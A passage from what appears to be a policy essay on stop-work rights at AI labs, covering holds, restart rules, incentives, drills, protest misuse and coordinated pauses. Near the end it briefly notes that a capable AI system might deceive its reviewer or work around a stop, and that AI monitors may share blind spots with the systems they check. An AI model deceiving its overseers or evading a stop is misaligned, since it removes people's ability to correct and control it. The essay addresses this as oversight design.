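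Alaga and Schuett suggest making it harder to resume than it was to stop, for example by requiring the model to pass a more demanding set of tests. This would help prevent restarts like OpenAI's in July, when the company repaired a service without finding out why it had crashed. It would also prolong needless halts. If every two-hour hold needed the five signatures that SLAC requires after a serious stop, staff would probably avoid calling holds. One reviewer's signature and a written explanation of the strange signal should be enough to end a short hold, and only long holds should need the board's approval. This is an inference from how laboratories and factories work, and nobody has compared restart rules at an AI lab.

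### Protection, pay and punishment

Protecting people who make honest mistakes reduces missed halts but allows some needless ones. A lab could protect anyone who calls a short hold because she sincerely believes there is a hazard, and ask for reasonable evidence before a long halt. The two Supreme Court rulings on refusing dangerous work suggest a similar approach.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge the decision, not its outcome. They warn that judging surgeons by outcomes leads some to refuse the sickest patients to keep their death rates down. Similarly, an engineer judged by her share of correct halts could protect her record by stopping work only when she is nearly certain she is right. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also withhold from the public the names of people who challenge a decision, so that junior staff can object without being punished for it. According to Hastings-Woodhouse,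 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further by letting an employee with a technical disagreement stay anonymous and send a surrogate to argue for her before a panel of three.

Paying for every report mostly produces needless ones, especially when a chatbot can write them. A lab could instead have colleagues judge the reports some months later and reward the best, without telling them which hazards proved real. The judges could ask whether the employee described what she saw accurately, checked the obvious explanations and admitted what she didn't know. A careful report of unexplained network traffic could then earn a reward even if the traffic came from a logging tool. The judges should come from another team, because colleagues who lost a weekend to a false alarm may judge the report harshly. The closest precedent is a manufacturer that rewarded the best safety suggestion each month,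 which is weak evidence that this would work in an AI lab. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a duty to report an unlawful act may work without any payment if the act already offends people.

A lab also needs some sanction for people who knowingly invent a hazard, such as someone who fakes a log to delay a rival team. Fabricated evidence should be enough to trigger the sanction, but the lab should not punish people for being wrong, even if they are wrong often.

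### The two-hour hold

On Friday night the engineer thinks there is a 3% chance that the model's code is reaching outside systems. As before, a real hazard would cause $500 million of damage. Under a hypothetical scheme, she phones the duty contact, who saves the state of the run and pauses it, which costs $50,000 in idle machines. The security specialist and a reviewer from another team then have two hours to examine the traffic. If the reviewer thinks the danger may be real, he extends the pause into a full halt, which costs $5 million if it proves needless. Otherwise the run resumes.

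If the reviewer never made mistakes, the hold would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a real hazard was above 0.01%, compared with 1% for a full halt. If he recognises 90% of real hazards and wrongly extends 5% of needless holds, a needless hold costs $300,000 on average, mostly because of the extensions. The threshold for the hold then rises to about 0.07%, still far below 1%.

That is the right threshold if she would otherwise do nothing. But she could also ask for the same review and let the run continue during it. If 2% of the damage would occur in those two hours, holding the run is better than reviewing it live only when the chance of a hazard is above about 0.6%. If half the damage would occur, the threshold is 0.02%. At a 3% chance of a hazard, she should hold the run in either case. Slow problems, such as an odd trend in test scores, usually warrant a report rather than a halt.

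A cheap hold doesn't automatically make it cheap for her. Her own threshold depends on what a mistake does to her career:

| Arrangement | Threshold for everyone combined | Her private threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt, mistake costs her $50,000 | 1% | 83% |
| Two-hour hold, mistake still costs her $50,000 | 0.07% | 85% |
| Two-hour hold, mistake costs her $500 | 0.07% | 5% |
| The same, with a chance of an award for a good report | 0.07% | 1% |

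The award in the last row is $5,000, and a well-documented report has an 8% chance of winning it, so its expected value to her is $400 whether or not the hazard is real. At a 12% chance, the expected value would be $600, and the award would reward invented hazards, as any flat payment does when it is too large. She may not need the award, though. If she values each dollar that others gain or lose at a tenth of a cent, her threshold in the third row falls from 5% to about 0.2%. A lab should therefore start with protection and treat any award as a thank-you.

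Punishing liars could undo all of this. Suppose the company dismisses anyone it believes invented a hazard, and it wrongly judges one honest mistake in 100 to be a lie. If dismissal would cost the engineer $2 million in unvested shares, a mistaken hold costs her an average of $20,500 instead of $500. Her private threshold rises from 5% to 69%. The company should therefore require strong proof of a lie and let people outside her chain of command decide.

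### What a year of holds costs

In the earlier example, 1,000 employees called twelve needless halts a year. If holds were easy to call, employees would call many more needless ones. The table assumes that every hold is needless, and its last column shows how often the scheme, to pay for itself, must catch a real hazard that staff would otherwise have missed.

| Holds per year | Share the reviewers wrongly extend | Cost of the holds | Cost of the extensions | Total | Must catch a real hazard every |
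|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 5% | $12 million | $60 million | $72 million | 7 years |
| 240 | 1% | $12 million | $12 million | $24 million | 21 years |
| 2,400 | 5% | $120 million | $600 million | $720 million | 8 months |

At a 5% error rate, most of the cost comes from the reviewers' mistakes rather than the staff's. A lab worried about the cost would do better to hire good reviewers than to discourage people from calling holds. But reviewers can handle only so many holds. At 240 a year, the lab is already paging them four or five times a week, often at night. Tired reviewers make more mistakes and may start to ignore the calls. At 2,400 holds a year, the lab should ask why its systems keep alarming people.

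### Measuring over-triggering when the truth stays hidden

A lab will rarely learn whether a halted run would have caused harm. Even when it does, the share of halts that proved right is a poor guide. The lab can learn more by creating some cases in which it already knows whether the run would cause harm.

A security team could plant harmless imitations of hazards, such as a program that sends meaningless data to an address the team controls. It could also plant innocent oddities, like an unannounced logging tool. How often people stop the run in each case shows more than either figure alone:

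| Holds on planted hazards | Holds on innocent oddities | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | People recognise hazards and act on them |
| 90% | 80% | People stop for almost anything |
| 20% | 2% | People hesitate, or notice only blatant hazards |
| 20% | 20% | People cannot tell the two apart |

The second row does not necessarily show over-triggering. With two-hour holds at the costs above, stopping for almost anything is worthwhile if more than about one strange event in 1,700 is a real hazard. The planted tests cannot measure that rate, but managers can at least debate it instead of whether their staff overreact.

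Small samples limit this method. If staff stop 24 of 40 planted hazards, their true rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 74%. Planted hazards may also be easier to spot than real ones. Too many of them would teach people that strange traffic is usually a drill, so the security team should use them sparingly. The team should also cancel each one before anyone extends a hold, and never punish people who miss one.

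Drills also test whether the stop works. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the US State Department rehearses its system for urgent intelligence warnings and aims to deliver the practice message in under ten minutes. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". One good reason to rehearse is that OpenAI's run in September should have stopped automatically and did not.

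For real events, a panel can read the logs of past halts as the employee saw them, without her name or the outcome, and decide whether it would have halted the work. Asking the panel for a probability would be less useful, because nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.05% chance from a 0.1% one. The panel should also review similar events that nobody halted. Suppose it reviews 60 of each, disagrees with 15 of the halts, and would have halted 30 of the other runs. A quarter of the halts then look unjustified, but hesitation is the bigger problem, because the panel would have halted half of the other runs. The panel could be wrong too, so a second panel should judge some of the same cases.

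The lab could then publish the number of holds, extensions and restarts, along with the results of its drills. Outsiders would need to read these carefully because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, frequent stops may reflect either alert supervisors or poor controls earlier on. They consider the most informative number to be the count of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them, before any stop was necessary. A lab could inflate that count by making trivial changes, so someone outside the lab should check a sample. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want labs to record how long it takes to understand a warning sign.

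### Holds as protest

AI employees increasingly want a say in what their employers do, and not only about safety. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise, and that one said a possible deal with the US defence department was part of the motivation. If 100 protesters each called a two-hour hold in turn, they could stop a run for more than eight days at a cost of $5 million.

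A lab could prevent most of this by barring anyone from stopping a run again without new evidence once a reviewer has cleared a hold on it. The rule could occasionally block someone who understands the old evidence better than the reviewer did, so anyone it blocks should have a quick appeal.

Protesters may also have better tools than a false hazard report. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, which argues for organising and striking over safety, claims that a company would have to negotiate if a dozen of its top researchers threatened to leave. People with that much leverage don't need to disguise a protest as a hazard. Junior staff have less leverage, and the essay explains that American workers who strike over something unrelated to their working conditions lose their legal protection against dismissal. A protected hold could therefore look safer to them than an open strike. Giving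 them a separate channel for disagreements about policy, with a panel that must answer, would reduce the temptation to misuse holds.

### Rivals, and pauses that last

According to *Axios' AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American AI leaders increasingly agree that no single lab can slow down alone without losing ground to competitors. This is a weak objection to two-hour holds. Even if all 240 of them fell on one run, they would delay it by 20 days, about half as long as Anthropic's current delay. Spread across a whole company, they would hardly affect its competitive position.

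The objection is much stronger against long pauses. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warns that employees might respond to a long pause by leaving for a rival and speeding up its work. It recommends giving them early notice, other projects or even several years of paid leave. These measures would be expensive, but they would remove one reason for staff to keep quiet about a hazard that could stop their project.

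Coordinated pausing deals with rivals more directly, but it can also invite false alarms. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold others back, or that a lagging one could do so to catch up. They expect transparent tests and whistleblowers to make this risky, since several teams would probably have to take part. They also fear that people will take later warnings less seriously if early pauses seem unnecessary. They thought the risk of Chinese companies catching up was overblown, partly because those companies seemed to be behind and had trouble getting advanced chips. They wrote that in 2023, however, and the strength of the argument depends on how large the lead is now.

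An agreement between companies to stop work may also violate competition law. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company could instead make its own commitment, with an auditor passing on the warnings. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes that staff at two labs agree to refuse the same dangerous work, since deals between unions attract less scrutiny. It concedes that its example may be on the border of legality.

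In June 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated pause mechanism whose use others could verify (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left the company, wants labs to start designing such mechanisms before the US government gets involved (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops take effect only after a set number of labs have signed up, so that a lab loses nothing by signing first.

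### Awards beside fortunes

A $5,000 award only has to outweigh what a person loses by calling a mistaken hold. If her shares are safe, she may lose only the equivalent of a few hundred dollars in embarrassment. The award may therefore be enough even though it is tiny compared with the pay of top researchers, some of whom received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International Business Times' OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

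No plausible award will help if people who call a hold are not safe from dismissal. For a researcher with $100 million in unvested shares, even a 0.1% risk of dismissal is an expected loss of $100,000. The company could promise that if it dismisses someone within a year of her calling a hold, her shares will keep vesting until an independent panel rules on the dismissal. Some people who expect to lose their jobs anyway would then call a hold for protection, as participants did in the laboratory experiment on false reports, so the panel would have to check whether the company had begun to dismiss them before the hold.

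### Hazards that no single person sees

A right to stop work helps only if somebody recognises the danger. Before the Hugging Face attack, each team at OpenAI had only part of the evidence. A searchable record of reports, and someone whose job is to connect them, would help more with this problem than a larger award.

Scheduled checks can also stop work even if no one has noticed a hazard. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board to vote before and after pre-training, before staff use the model internally, and whenever it gains new permissions. Each time, the technical teams would have to show that continuing is safe, and approval would require more than a simple majority. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that labs decide in advance which findings they must resolve before the next important step. They call unresolved findings "review debt". Both ideas would delay harmless runs too, so they make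 sense mainly at the few points where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

### More alerts than people can judge

As AI systems take over more of the research, they will probably produce alerts faster than people can review them. Suppose each alert takes two reviewers two hours. Six reviewers working eight-hour days can clear 12 a day. If automated research produces 40 a day, the backlog grows by 28 every day and reviews soon run late.

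AI models can do the first check, as Claude did when Anthropic searched its records, but they may share a blind spot with the system they are checking. A capable system might also deceive the reviewer or work around the stop, and then the authority to stop it would be of little use by itself. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop would have been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for one, while cases of economic or informational harm mostly lacked anyone with the authority. Both models could have made the same errors, but the results suggest that a lab should test its off-switch before debating who may use it.

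The lab can also slow its research to match the pace of its reviewers. If it allowed no new runs while more than 50 alerts were waiting, the backlog in this example would block new runs on the second day. This borrows from stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move past a preset limit. Teams that want to start a run would then have reason to fix whatever keeps setting off the alerts. They would have as much reason to make the monitor less sensitive, so someone else should control its settings.
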